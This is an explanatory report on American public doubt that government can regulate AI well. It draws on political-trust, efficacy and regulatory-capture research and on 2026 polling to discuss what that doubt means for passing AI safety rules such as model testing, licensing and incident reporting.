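# Public doubt that government can regulate AI, and what it means for passing AI safety rules

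## What it means to doubt that government can regulate AI

Most Americans want more regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), and most doubt that their government would do it well. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a June and July survey, 68% of US adults said government had done too little to regulate AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from February, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate it effectively. The levels vary with the sample and the wording. In a June poll of registered voters reported by Columbia Gorge News, only 45% chose "too little". An earlier review of surveys mainly from North America and Europe, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), found a similar pattern of general support for AI governance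 and low to middling trust in governments to do it well.

Many people must hold both views at once. Annenberg also asked the public its question in February and March, and 65% said "too little". Shares of 65% and 67% in one population must overlap by at least 32 points, so at least about a third of adults want more from a government they expect to do the job badly. These views are an odd pair but don't contradict each other, because "too little" is already a complaint about government, and anyone who has watched officials do too little has some reason to doubt that they will do better. It is harder to say how this doubt affects the prospects of AI safety rules. It might turn people against the rules, leave them in favor but unwilling to do anything to support them, or make no difference.

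The rules at issue apply mostly to companies that build the most capable AI models. Testing rules require developers to check a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks, before releasing it. Licensing rules forbid companies to build or sell certain models without a permit. Incident reporting rules require developers to tell an agency when something goes wrong. Some proposals would also let officials halt a release they judge too dangerous. The government needs fairly little to run incident reporting, just a place to send reports and someone to read them, but halting a release is much harder because officials must understand the model, decide quickly and then defend the decision in court against a rich company. A low opinion of government might therefore reduce support for some rules more than others.

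### Cannot, will not, too late

Suppose Congress is considering a testing rule that bars companies from releasing a new model until they have run safety tests and a federal agency has accepted the results. Three people tell a pollster that they have no confidence in the rule.

One of them thinks the agency's staff would not understand the models well enough to tell a thorough test from a sham. This is a doubt about government's competence. Another thinks the staff would be able to, but that Congress might not pass the rule, and that even if it did, the staff's political superiors would never delay a product launch by a company that spends heavily on lobbying. This is a doubt about government's will to regulate. The third has no particular objection to government, but thinks powerful AI is coming regardless, and that if one company's model fails its tests, another company or country will release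 an equivalent. This is fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come whatever anyone does, so action is pointless.

All three give the same answer in the poll, but what would reassure one would not reassure the others. Hiring good engineers might win over someone who doubts the government's competence. Someone who doubts its will to regulate would want protection from lobbying, or an agency head whom politicians cannot easily fire. None of these measures would persuade the fatalist, who would consider even a well-run testing agency a waste of time.

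"Cannot" also has more than one meaning. *New Measures of Subjective Political Efficacy and Political Trust* (Shingles, 1987), a report on new questions for a long-running American election survey, separates officials' personal ability (their intelligence, knowledge and skills) from the power their institutions give them to get things done. An agency with excellent engineers still cannot enforce a testing rule if the law gives it no right to see the results.

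Some survey questions mainly measure one kind of doubt. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 figures in which 63% of Americans said that regulators lack the understanding of emerging technologies needed to regulate them. That question measures almost entirely competence belief, a person's estimate of whether government is able to make and enforce a rule that works. Pew's question about confidence is less specific. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, lack of confidence rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. A change in federal agencies' technical skill cannot explain both shifts, so many answers probably reflect will belief, a person's estimate of whether government will choose to act, although partisans may also rate the other side's officials as less able.

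### Trust and cynicism

Doubts about competence and will both fall under what political scientists call political trust, a general expectation that government acts honestly, competently and in the public's interest. In a 2018 research review, Citrin and Stoker describe trust as a relation in which A trusts B to do X. X matters here because somebody can trust the federal government to run air traffic control but not to judge an AI model. The most common American survey question on trust is about how often one can trust "the government in Washington to do what is right". This leaves X almost entirely unspecified, so a person's answer is at best a rough guide to what they expect from an AI regulator.

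Citrin and Stoker also separate mistrust, which is skepticism about whether someone deserves trust, from distrust, which is a settled belief that they do not. Pew's 67% combines people who have "not too much" confidence with people who have none, so a fair number of them are probably only wary.

Cynicism is the narrower habit of attributing what politicians do to self-serving motives. A cynic doubts officials' will to regulate AI but may think they are very capable.

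Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, breaks distrust into judgments that government is incompetent, that it behaves unethically, and that its interests differ from the citizen's own. The first is the "cannot" doubt, and the other two are different reasons for thinking government "will not" regulate. An official might block a testing rule because a company has promised them a job, or because they sincerely believe that fast AI development matters more than safety. A citizen who wants the rule loses in both cases, but the official has acted unethically only in the first. Bertsou's scheme does not cover fatalism about AI, because a fatalist need not be judging government at all. The relevant research on fatalism is the work on efficacy.

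### Efficacy

Efficacy is, roughly, the belief that action works. Political scientists and psychologists developed the idea separately, and they use the word for several different beliefs.

The concept of political efficacy comes from election surveys at the University of Michigan. The Michigan group introduced its questions in 1952 without an overarching theory, because it thought them interesting and relevant to the politics of the time. As Arzheimer (2008) recounts in *Political Efficacy*, Campbell, Gurin and Miller defined the concept in 1954 as the feeling that what an individual does in politics can make a difference, and hence that civic duties are worth performing. In 1959 Robert Lane pointed out that the questions mixed two different beliefs, and George Balch confirmed this with data some fifteen years later. The first, external efficacy, is the belief that government responds to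 what citizens do and say. People who agree with the survey statement "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think" have low external efficacy. The second, internal efficacy, is the belief that one is able to understand politics and take part in it. Another survey statement, that politics is too complicated for a person like the respondent to follow, concerns this belief.

Researchers have often confused external efficacy with trust. In Shingles's distinction, which draws on the sociologist William Gamson, a trusting person expects good results whether or not people take part, while a person with high external efficacy expects results because people take part. Someone with low trust and high external efficacy might believe that senators would ignore AI safety if left alone, but that ten thousand phone calls would scare them into voting for a testing rule.

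Even this leaves out whether government does its job well. *Internal, External, and Government Political Efficacy*, a study of American panel data, adds a separate measure, "government efficacy", for the perceived competence of democratic institutions. The belief that government is competent to regulate AI is a specific form of this broader belief.

In psychology, the idea grew out of research on treating fear. Bandura (1977), in *Self-efficacy*, distinguished an efficacy expectation, the conviction that one can perform a behavior, from an outcome expectancy, the estimate that the behavior will lead to a certain result. A person can easily believe "I could write a decent letter to my senator" (an efficacy expectation) without believing "a letter would change the vote" (an outcome expectancy), or the reverse.

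*Self efficacy mechanism in human agency* (Bandura, 1982) uses the distinction to explain why people give up. Some doubt that they can do what the task requires. Others are sure of their abilities but expect an unresponsive or hostile environment to make the effort useless. Teaching skills helps people who doubt themselves, but it does little for people who think nobody is listening unless their environment also changes. Bandura also described collective efficacy, the belief that a group acting together can reach its goal. This probably matters more for legislation than individual efficacy, because few people expect their own phone call to pass an act of Congress, but they may disagree about whether a few hundred thousand calls could.

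Response efficacy, the belief that a proposed remedy would reduce a threat, comes from research on messages that frighten people. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, pairs it with self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry out the remedy. Both belong to a model that Witte proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), which built on earlier theories by Leventhal, Rogers and others. In the model, people judge how serious a threat is and then, if it seems serious, whether anything can avert it. If they conclude that nothing can, they manage their fear instead of the danger. One of Witte's examples is a person at risk of skin cancer who decides it is too late to prevent it and prefers not to think about it, and the statement "It's too late to stop AI" has the same form.

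In most of Witte's cases, people act to protect themselves, as when they apply sunscreen. With a law, more steps separate the act from the protection, and a person can doubt any of them. Someone who thinks a testing rule is worth campaigning for would ordinarily have to believe most of the following.

| Belief about the testing rule | Term |
|---|---|
| I understand the issue well enough to take part | Internal efficacy |
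| Enough of us acting together could get the rule passed | Collective efficacy |
| Legislators respond to what citizens say | External efficacy |
| Officials will choose to apply the rule to powerful companies | Will belief |
| The agency is able to judge the tests and enforce the rule | Competence belief |
| Safety tests, if companies really carry them out, reduce the danger | Response efficacy |

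Fatalism about AI strikes at the bottom row. A person who rejects that one has no reason to care about the rest.

### Justified doubt

Low confidence in government may accurately reflect its record. If an agency has a tiny budget and has never rejected a product, a citizen has good reason to expect it to approve AI models with little scrutiny. Bertsou accepts that distrust is appropriate toward an institution that does not deserve trust, and describes a liberal tradition, going back to Madison, Hume and Bentham, that urges citizens to be suspicious of anyone who holds power. But Bertsou worries about distrust that never gets resolved. Citizens cannot switch governments as customers switch companies, so distrust helps them only if they can replace the official or reform the institution. If one government after another looks untrustworthy, people start to doubt elections as well.

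A fatalist goes further, from thinking "this government has done badly" to thinking "nothing can work". Suppose, for illustration, that a person gives the testing rule a 50% chance of passing and the agency a 40% chance of enforcing it properly if it passes, and thinks proper enforcement would cut the risk of a serious accident by a third. This person has little confidence in government, but the expected cut in risk is still about 7% (0.5 × 0.4 × 1/3), and it would be larger if the agency were better funded. A fatalist thinks even proper enforcement wouldn't reduce the risk, so the expected cut is zero however much Congress or the agency improves.

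One way to tell a doubter from a fatalist is to ask what would change their mind. A doubter can usually name something, such as a competent head of testing or a large fine that a company actually paid, but a fatalist cannot. A question about confidence alone does not distinguish between them, so the 67% cannot be read as a count of fatalists.

Fatalism could also be correct. If equivalent models would appear elsewhere on the same day whatever the United States did, an American testing rule would achieve very little. But that claim needs evidence about technology and rival developers, and a poor opinion of Congress is not such evidence. The claim is also easy to overstate, because a rule that only delays a dangerous model by a year still gives people a year to prepare.

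### What doubt might affect

Policy support means agreeing with a rule as a survey describes it, which requires nothing more of the respondent. Willingness to act means being willing to give time or money to support the rule, or to vote based on it instead of issues such as taxes or health care. Political feasibility is the chance that lawmakers enact a proposal, that it remains in force, and that officials enforce it.

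Doubt could affect any of these without affecting the others. In their review of surveys, Dreksler and colleagues caution that people's opinions do not translate directly into action. A person who likes the idea of safety tests may tell a pollster so but never call a senator, because the call seems futile. Doubt might also reduce support itself, if people who would welcome the tests in principle object to giving a clumsy agency power over a technology it does not understand. High support in polls is good evidence that doubt is not reducing support, but it is almost no evidence of whether doubt keeps supporters from acting.

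Whether AI rules are passed and enforced depends on legislators, companies and courts as well as the public. Public doubt could still matter indirectly, since a legislator who expects no voter to punish inaction can let a popular bill die. Distrust may also hamper a rule after it passes. Bertsou describes a vicious circle in which governments struggle to govern people who distrust them, perform worse as a result, and so earn more distrust. The circle is probably weaker for AI testing than for taxes or vaccination, because companies do most of the complying. Incident reporting may be an exception, to the extent that it relies on employees and users, who must think it worthwhile to come forward.

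## Why distrust of government could lower or raise demand for rules

Much American research on political trust supports the idea that people who think government does things badly want it to do less. But economists who compared dozens of countries found that where people trust one another less, they want more regulation, even if they think the officials in charge are corrupt. These findings conflict partly because the American research is about distrust of government, while the economists were mainly interested in distrust of other people and of companies.

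### When some people pay and others benefit

*Why the public doesn't buy social security accounts* (2005), a Vanderbilt University op-ed by the political scientist Marc Hetherington, argued that distrust lowers support for government programs. Hetherington was writing about President George W. Bush's unpopular plan for private accounts in Social Security, the public pension system. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government to do the right thing most or all of the time fell from 65% in 1966 to 25% in 1980. Hetherington argued that Americans had not become much more conservative over that period and would still pay for good highways, a clean environment and better schools, but had become reluctant to support programs that they would pay for without benefiting.

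Welfare is the standard example. Middle-class taxpayers pay for it and get nothing in return, so they have to trust that the money improves anyone's life. Social Security requires much less trust because the people who pay into it can see retirees getting their checks.

The argument also explains how a popular plan can lose public support. In 1993 most Americans approved of President Bill Clinton's health care reform, and by late 1994 most did not. In Hetherington's account, conservatives turned opinion by telling people who liked their existing insurance that they would have less coverage and less choice. Americans already distrusted government, so opponents only had to convince them that the plan would require a sacrifice. Distrust did not help conservatives where they could not point to a sacrifice. When Republicans in Congress tried to abolish the Department of Education and end funding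 for public television, the public objected, although about 75% of Americans distrusted the government.

People can also sacrifice their principles when they support a policy. Conservatives give up more ideologically than liberals do by supporting higher government spending, and Rudolph and Evans (2005), in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending*, found that trust mattered more for conservatives' support. For conservative policies, the pattern reverses. Hetherington and Rudolph told Sides (2015) that under Bush, liberals who trusted the government were much more likely than other liberals to support the Iraq War. They also found that trust was unrelated to support for tax cuts as economic stimulus, presumably because a tax cut does not feel like a sacrifice.

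Distrust lowers support more when a policy's benefits are delayed. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) showed a national sample of Americans a Social Security reform with immediate costs, and randomly varied how soon the benefits would arrive. Support fell as the benefits moved further into the future, but almost entirely among people who did not trust government to use resources wisely. The effect was strongest when the researchers encouraged people to think about short-term costs to themselves. Distrustful people have reason to dislike delay, because it gives later politicians time to break the promise or spend the money on something else. This problem is severe for AI safety rules, because companies must pay for tests now to prevent accidents that may be years away, and the public can't see the accidents that the rules prevent.

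Trust also seems to affect opinion only on the issues people have in mind when they think about government. Hetherington and Husser's *How Trust Matters* (2012) found that trust usually shaped Americans' views of programs aimed at racial minorities. In 2004, when the news was full of terrorism and war, it shaped their views of defense and foreign policy instead.

Most of this research compares trusting people with distrustful ones, who may differ in other ways. In experiments that changed people's trust, support for redistribution hardly moved (Peyton, 2020, *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*; Devine, 2024, *Political trust and redistribution preferences*).

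### Why expecting failure can be reasonable

Hetherington treats distrust as a fact about voters, without asking whether it is justified. Public choice, a branch of economics that studies the incentives of politicians, officials and lobbyists, gives reasons to think it often is. The economist George Stigler argued that an industry generally acquires its own regulation and has it run for its own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses this reasoning to argue against a central AI regulator, and notes that capture need not involve corruption. An agency will usually have to ask the company that built a model how it works, and could come to see the risks as the company does.

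Capture is especially likely in AI regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that favor it: rapid innovation, an industry that knows much more than its regulator, and resources concentrated in a few companies. Sincere safety advocates may also contribute to capture. R Street, an American think tank that favors limited government, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to them. The name comes from laws against selling liquor on Sundays, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because the laws shut down their legal competition. Similarly, a safety group might want licenses for powerful models because it fears a catastrophe, and a large AI company might want them because its smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

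There is some evidence that companies try to shape AI rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, from the Irish research lab AIAL, examined 100 articles published around the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and three international AI summits. It found 249 cases that fit known patterns of capture. This suggests that such influence is easy to find, but the count cannot measure how often companies got the rules they wanted.

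Whether someone who expects capture should oppose a rule depends on how capture would affect it. If the agency merely becomes lax, the rule may still be slightly better than nothing. If large companies use the rule to keep out competitors, it could be worse than nothing, and then opposing it makes sense. But rejecting a new regulator would not get rid of the problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that large technology companies have often turned existing regulations to their advantage.

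### "Government is bad, but business is worse"

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation and Distrust*, tried to explain why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. In their model, families raise children to be either civic or uncivic. As adults, people can do routine work, which is valued at zero, or start a business. Each business produces an output between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Civic owners do no damage, but an uncivic owner does damage *e* to society, perhaps by polluting or selling dangerous goods. Because *e* is greater than 1, every uncivic business does more harm than good.

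The public then votes on whether to regulate, which means that nobody may open a business without an official's permission. Officials come from the same population as everyone else, and they cannot tell civic owners from uncivic ones. Civic officials refuse everybody because they fear the damage. Uncivic officials sell permits, and they make the most money by charging a bribe of 1/2. Civic owners refuse to pay. So a business opens only if its owner is uncivic, is productive enough to afford the bribe, and happens to get an uncivic official.

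Whether regulation is worth having depends on *α*, the share of people who are civic. The table shows society's net output with and without regulation, leaving out a tiny bonus for civic owners that breaks ties in the model. The last two columns use *e* = 1.5 as an example.

| Policy | Net output | Nobody civic (*α* = 0) | Everybody civic (*α* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1/2 − (1 − *α*)*e* | −1 | 0.5 |
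| Regulation | (1 − *α*)² × (3/4 − *e*)/2 | −0.375 | 0 |

When everybody is civic, regulation only gets in the way. When nobody is civic, every official is corrupt and every business that opens is harmful, but the bribe keeps half of the harmful businesses out, so people are better off with regulation. With these numbers, regulation stops being worthwhile once about 63% of people are civic. Aghion and colleagues sum up the view of people in a society where nobody is civic as "Government is bad, but business is worse." These people want even more control than they have, because banning private business altogether would raise net output to 0.

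Regulation in turn affects how families raise their children. Without regulation, civic and uncivic owners earn about the same, and the small bonus makes it slightly better to be civic. When there is regulation, uncivic people can bribe their way into business and collect bribes as officials, while civic people do neither. Families then prefer to raise uncivic children, which increases the need for regulation. Society settles into one of two stable states, either civic people with no regulation or uncivic people with heavy regulation. Small changes in the share of civic people do not move it from one to the other.

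### The evidence from countries and individuals

To test the model, Aghion and colleagues measured distrust as the share of people in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, who said one can't be too careful in dealing with others. Across 57 countries, distrust accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of legal steps needed to open a business (measured on a logarithmic scale). Their estimates imply that a country where distrust is 10 percentage points higher than in an otherwise similar country requires about 15% more steps. Other kinds of regulation also rise with distrust, but the strength of the relationship varies. Distrust accounts for only 11% of the variation in how rigid employment law is. In a 2009 working-paper version, Aghion and colleagues put the figure at 34% for price controls and 65% for minimum-wage regulation, though the minimum-wage figure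 is based on just 21 countries.

A country's laws may not reflect what its people want, so the researchers also looked at public demand for regulation. About 92% of Russians and 82% of East Germans wanted the government to control wages, compared with 60% of the French and fewer than half of people in English-speaking and Nordic countries. Support for wage controls was generally higher in countries with more distrust.

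Individuals' answers are more relevant to AI because they separate distrust of companies from distrust of officials. The World Values Survey asked people to choose a point on a ten-point scale between "people should take more responsibility to provide for themselves" and "the government should take more responsibility". The researchers adjusted for country, age, gender, education and income, and found that people with no confidence in major companies were 0.20 points closer to the government end than other people were. People who distrusted others in general were 0.16 points closer. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03 points, which could easily be chance. The effects are small, but they suggest that people who distrusted companies wanted slightly more government, and that distrusting officials did not lead people to want less.

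The results were similar in a 2006 survey in 28 formerly communist countries. People who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy might sometimes be preferable to a market economy, and people who distrusted the government were about 3 points more likely. So people who distrusted the government were still somewhat more willing to let it run the economy. However, the analysis left out everyone who answered that the choice of system did not matter "for people like me". Some of them were probably the most resigned respondents, so the result does not show what fatalists want.

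The researchers also used the end of communism to study how regulation affects trust. Communist governments had banned nearly all private business. Their successors allowed it subject to permits, which corrupt officials could sell. The model predicts that such a change in a low-trust country will increase corruption and the demand for control, and reduce trust. Most of this seems to have happened. In the 2006 survey, 81% of households said corruption had increased since 1989. Between 1990 and 2000, the share of people who thought taking a bribe could be justified rose by 7.7 percentage points more in formerly communist countries than in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Hostility to competition also rose more, and distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 points more. But distrust of other people, which is central to the theory, rose by only 2.5 points more, a difference that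 is not statistically significant, though the rise was clearer among the young.

These findings fit the model but don't prove that distrust causes demand for regulation. To prove that, the researchers would have needed something that changes trust without affecting regulation in any other way, and they could not find it. Inherited legal systems don't qualify, because the colonists who brought their laws to a country also brought their beliefs. Among poor countries, distrust and regulation are not correlated, which Aghion and colleagues attribute partly to formerly communist countries that had not yet settled into a stable state. The collapse of communism changed incomes, jobs and much else along with regulation. The researchers adjusted for growth, unemployment and inequality, but could hardly adjust for every other change.

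Safety tests for AI systems also differ greatly from permits for shops. Officials in the model may be corrupt, but they are never incompetent, because they only have to say yes or no and cannot tell good businesses from bad ones anyway. An AI testing rule is meant to separate safe systems from dangerous ones. People who think officials cannot do this have a reason to doubt the rule, and the model does not include that reason.

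### Government compared with companies

Voters cannot choose an ideal regulator. If they reject a testing rule, they mostly leave safety to the companies that build the models. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) compares government with companies to criticize supporters of licensing and audits, who in its view list the companies' failings without showing that government would do better. It argues that government lacks technical expertise and responds slowly, and that self-regulation sometimes works, especially when ordinary users can see the improvement. But users can't see many of the dangers that safety rules address. They notice when a chatbot gives bad answers, but not when it could help someone break into a computer network. Opponents of regulation have to make the same comparison, because even if an agency would often fail, the companies might fail more often.

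As an invented example, suppose a testing rule averts harm worth 100 if government carries it out well, averts nothing if it does not, and costs 20 either way. If *p* is the chance that government carries it out well, the rule's expected value is 100*p* − 20. A person who puts *p* at 0.6 values the rule at 40. If a scandal at the agency lowers *p* to 0.4, the value falls by half, to 20. This person should still support the rule unless *p* falls below 0.2.

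This assumes that the companies would do nothing on their own. Suppose instead that the person expects voluntary testing to avert harm worth 25 at no cost to the public. If they must choose between voluntary testing and the rule, the rule is better when *p* is 0.6 (40 against 25) but worse when *p* is 0.4 (20 against 25). So this loss of confidence in government would turn them against the rule, while someone who expects nothing from companies would still favor it.

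Supporters must also decide whether to campaign for the rule. Suppose a group of them expects nothing from voluntary testing. They think a campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, and it would take effort worth 3. When *p* is 0.6, the campaign is worth 4 to them (10% of 40), so they go ahead. When *p* is 0.4, it is worth only 2, so they don't campaign, although they would still tell a pollster that they support the rule. If they also start to doubt that legislators listen, and expect a gain of only 5 points, the campaign is worth just 1. Doubt may therefore reduce campaigning well before it reduces stated support.

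Few people calculate like this, and some campaign out of duty or anger whatever the odds. The example also assumes that a campaign can help pass the rule but not improve how officials apply it. Someone who thinks an agency will do its job only if the public watches it closely may get involved because they have little confidence in it.

### What the theories predict for AI

If Hetherington is right, distrust of government should make little difference to support for AI safety rules as polls usually describe them, because the burden appears to fall on companies. Distrust should matter more when a question mentions a burden on the respondent, such as higher prices or a longer wait for new products. It should also matter more among conservatives, who give up a principle when they support regulation, and as AI becomes one of the main things people associate with government. It would count against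 the argument if distrustful people supported AI rules as much as everyone else even after hearing about the burdens on them.

If people reason as public choice economists do, distrust of government should reduce their support most for licensing, because large companies could use it to keep out rivals, and least for incident reporting, because it gives officials few favors to hand out.

The theory of Aghion and colleagues predicts that support for AI regulation will depend mainly on what people think of AI companies. People who distrust the companies should want more regulation even if they also distrust the government. They may also prefer outright bans to licenses, since a corrupt official can sell a license but has less to sell under a ban.

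The expected-value example implies that people with little confidence in government will support AI rules about as much as other people do, but will be less willing to call a legislator, give money or change their vote. This prediction would be wrong if doubters were both less supportive and less active, or if they were more active than other people.

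## What polls show about confidence in government and support for AI rules

American pollsters have repeatedly asked about confidence in government and demand for AI rules since 2023. They usually publish the two results separately, so the polls provide good evidence of how common each view is but little evidence of how one affects the other.

### Confidence in government

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) gives the full responses behind the finding that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively". Pew surveyed 5,119 adults between February 17 and 23, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. It also asked about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew had previously asked both questions in August 2024.

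| Confidence | Government, 2024 | Government, 2026 | Companies, 2024 | Companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 5% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Some | 22% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much | 41% | 41% | 39% | 38% |
| None | 21% | 26% | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 9% | 7% | 8% | 6% |

The share of adults who lack confidence in government rose from 62% to 67%, and the whole increase was in "none" answers. About a quarter of adults now have no confidence at all, though most doubters still have a little. Only 5% of adults expressed strong confidence by choosing either of the top two answers.

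In late January, Fox News (2026) asked 1,005 registered voters a similar question, and 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Another 36% had at least some confidence, compared with 25% in Pew's survey. The two polls sampled different populations, and almost everyone in the Fox poll took a side, while 7% of Pew's respondents were unsure.

In Fox's polls, the share of respondents confident that government can regulate AI fell from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the drop as evidence of growing doubt, but Fox described opinion as largely consistent. Fox's reading is safer because the drop is only 3 points, and the 2026 poll alone has a margin of error that large.

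In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults taken from May 13 to 15, two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably would not make sure people use AI appropriately (CBS News, 2026). Majorities in every age group and at every education level took this view.

Pew's "effectively" and Fox's "ability" are mostly about competence. CBS's question is closer to will belief, because a policy that Congress never passes cannot ensure anything. But it calls for a forecast, and people could give the same negative answer for different reasons. One person may expect Congress to do nothing, while another expects it to pass a law that an agency then handles badly. A fatalist would presumably answer "certainly will not". We would therefore expect more doubters in the CBS poll than in Pew's, yet the shares were about the same. The answer scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but many people probably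 answer both questions from a single general impression of Washington.

### The change of president

The overall Pew figures don't show that Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in government on AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second.

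Pew's question about companies helps to explain these changes. The share of Democrats who doubted companies rose by only 6 points, from 59% to 65%, while the share who doubted government rose by 20 points. General gloom about AI should have raised both by about the same amount, so most of the 20-point change seems to be about government. The Republican change is harder to interpret. Republicans became 9 points less doubtful of government and 7 points less doubtful of companies, so they may have become more positive about AI in general.

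Democrats also blame President Trump in particular. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in the February and March survey, 73% of Democrats said Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 election, would have handled AI regulation better than Trump. Only 8% of Republicans agreed. Even so, this 65-point gap was the smallest among the survey's eight issues, and 24% of all respondents expected the two to do about equally well. Much of the Democrats' doubt could fade if their party won back the presidency, though Republicans might then lose confidence again.

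Partisanship does not explain all the doubt, since 61% of Republicans lacked confidence while their party held the White House. In Fox's January poll, the main groups with confident majorities were supporters of Trump's MAGA movement (57%), Republican men (55%) and people who called themselves very conservative (52%).

Most Americans don't trust one party more than the other on AI. In a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC ran from September 24 to 28, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% trusted neither (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans preferred their own party, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. One respondent, a science teacher in Utah,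 doubted the will of both parties, telling them that anyone in Washington was "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves".

An October Reuters/Ipsos poll came closest to directly measuring whether voters think the government has the will to regulate AI. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. A third of Republicans agreed about the administration, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

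### Distrust beyond AI

Low confidence in government on AI follows a decline in general trust in government that began in the 1960s. The national government ranked last of 25 sectors in Gallup's 2025 ratings, below the pharmaceutical industry, according to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), an article from the University of Southern California (USC).

Trust in government information is also low. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of adults trust information from government agencies, and that trust in federal information has fallen on a range of major issues since 2024. This could be a problem for a testing rule, because much of the public might not believe an agency's announcement that a model had passed its safety tests.

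Whether Americans distrust government more than companies depends on the question. In Pew's 2026 survey, 67% doubted government and 59% doubted companies. In October, USC surveyed 2,980 adults about the development of data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems. In that survey, 71% said they did not trust big tech companies at all to do what is best for society, while 59% distrusted the national government.

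The wording may explain the reversal. Pew asked whether government would regulate effectively, which is mainly about skill, and whether companies would behave responsibly, which is mainly about motives. USC asked about motives in both cases. People may think government is worse at its job but companies have worse intentions. The phrase "big tech" or the unpopularity of data centers could also explain the difference, but other polls find similarly harsh views of the industry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies in late September. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% worried companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026). According to Aghion and colleagues' theory, this kind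 of distrust should increase demand for rules.

Americans are also unusually worried about AI itself. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) report in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that half were more concerned than excited about it in June 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. However, people in a country could easily be very worried about AI and have little doubt about their government, or the reverse.

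Americans' opinions of foreign regulators suggest that partisan differences in trust don't come only from people's views of the current president. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that Americans' trust in the European Union to regulate AI effectively varied by party, as did their trust in the United States, while members of both parties distrusted China. Since neither American party runs the European Union, partisans presumably answered partly from their views of its style of government or of regulation in general.

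### Demand for rules

About as many Americans want more AI regulation as doubt government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys asked whether government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and USC's October survey asked a very similar question. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether people wanted more regulation, and Reuters/Ipsos asked about stricter regulation.

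| Survey | Date (2026) | View | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | Feb.–Mar. | Government has done too little | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Annenberg | June–July | Government has done too little | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| Navigator | October | Wants more regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October | Supports stricter regulation | Most | 80% | 61% |
| USC | October | Government is doing too little | 76% | 86% | 68% |

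Most of the differences in the table are between pollsters, so they don't establish a steady rise. Annenberg found an increase of 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2), so there may have been no change. It also compared the answers of 1,241 people who took part both times, which is a more sensitive test. Their average change was 3.4 points, and the interval still just included zero. The surveys did detect a larger change over the same months, a rise of about 12 points in opposition to new data centers in people's own areas.

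Navigator found a somewhat larger increase, from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Demand was already high in April 2025, when the Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found that 69% of adults thought government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 15% thought it was.

People who like AI want more regulation too, though by smaller margins. In Annenberg's first survey, 83% of those who expected AI to have a very negative effect on the country said government had done too little, compared with 57% of those who expected equally good and bad effects and 43% of those who expected a very positive effect. Navigator found that 57% of people who love AI wanted more regulation, and in USC's survey 73% of daily users said government was doing too little.

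Figures for smaller groups need more caution. Annenberg's press release reported that 72% of independents said "too little" in the first survey, but its later table gave 61% for the same interviews. The later table grouped people who had not stated a party with independents. This enlarged group had only 162 people, so moving a few of them made a large difference.

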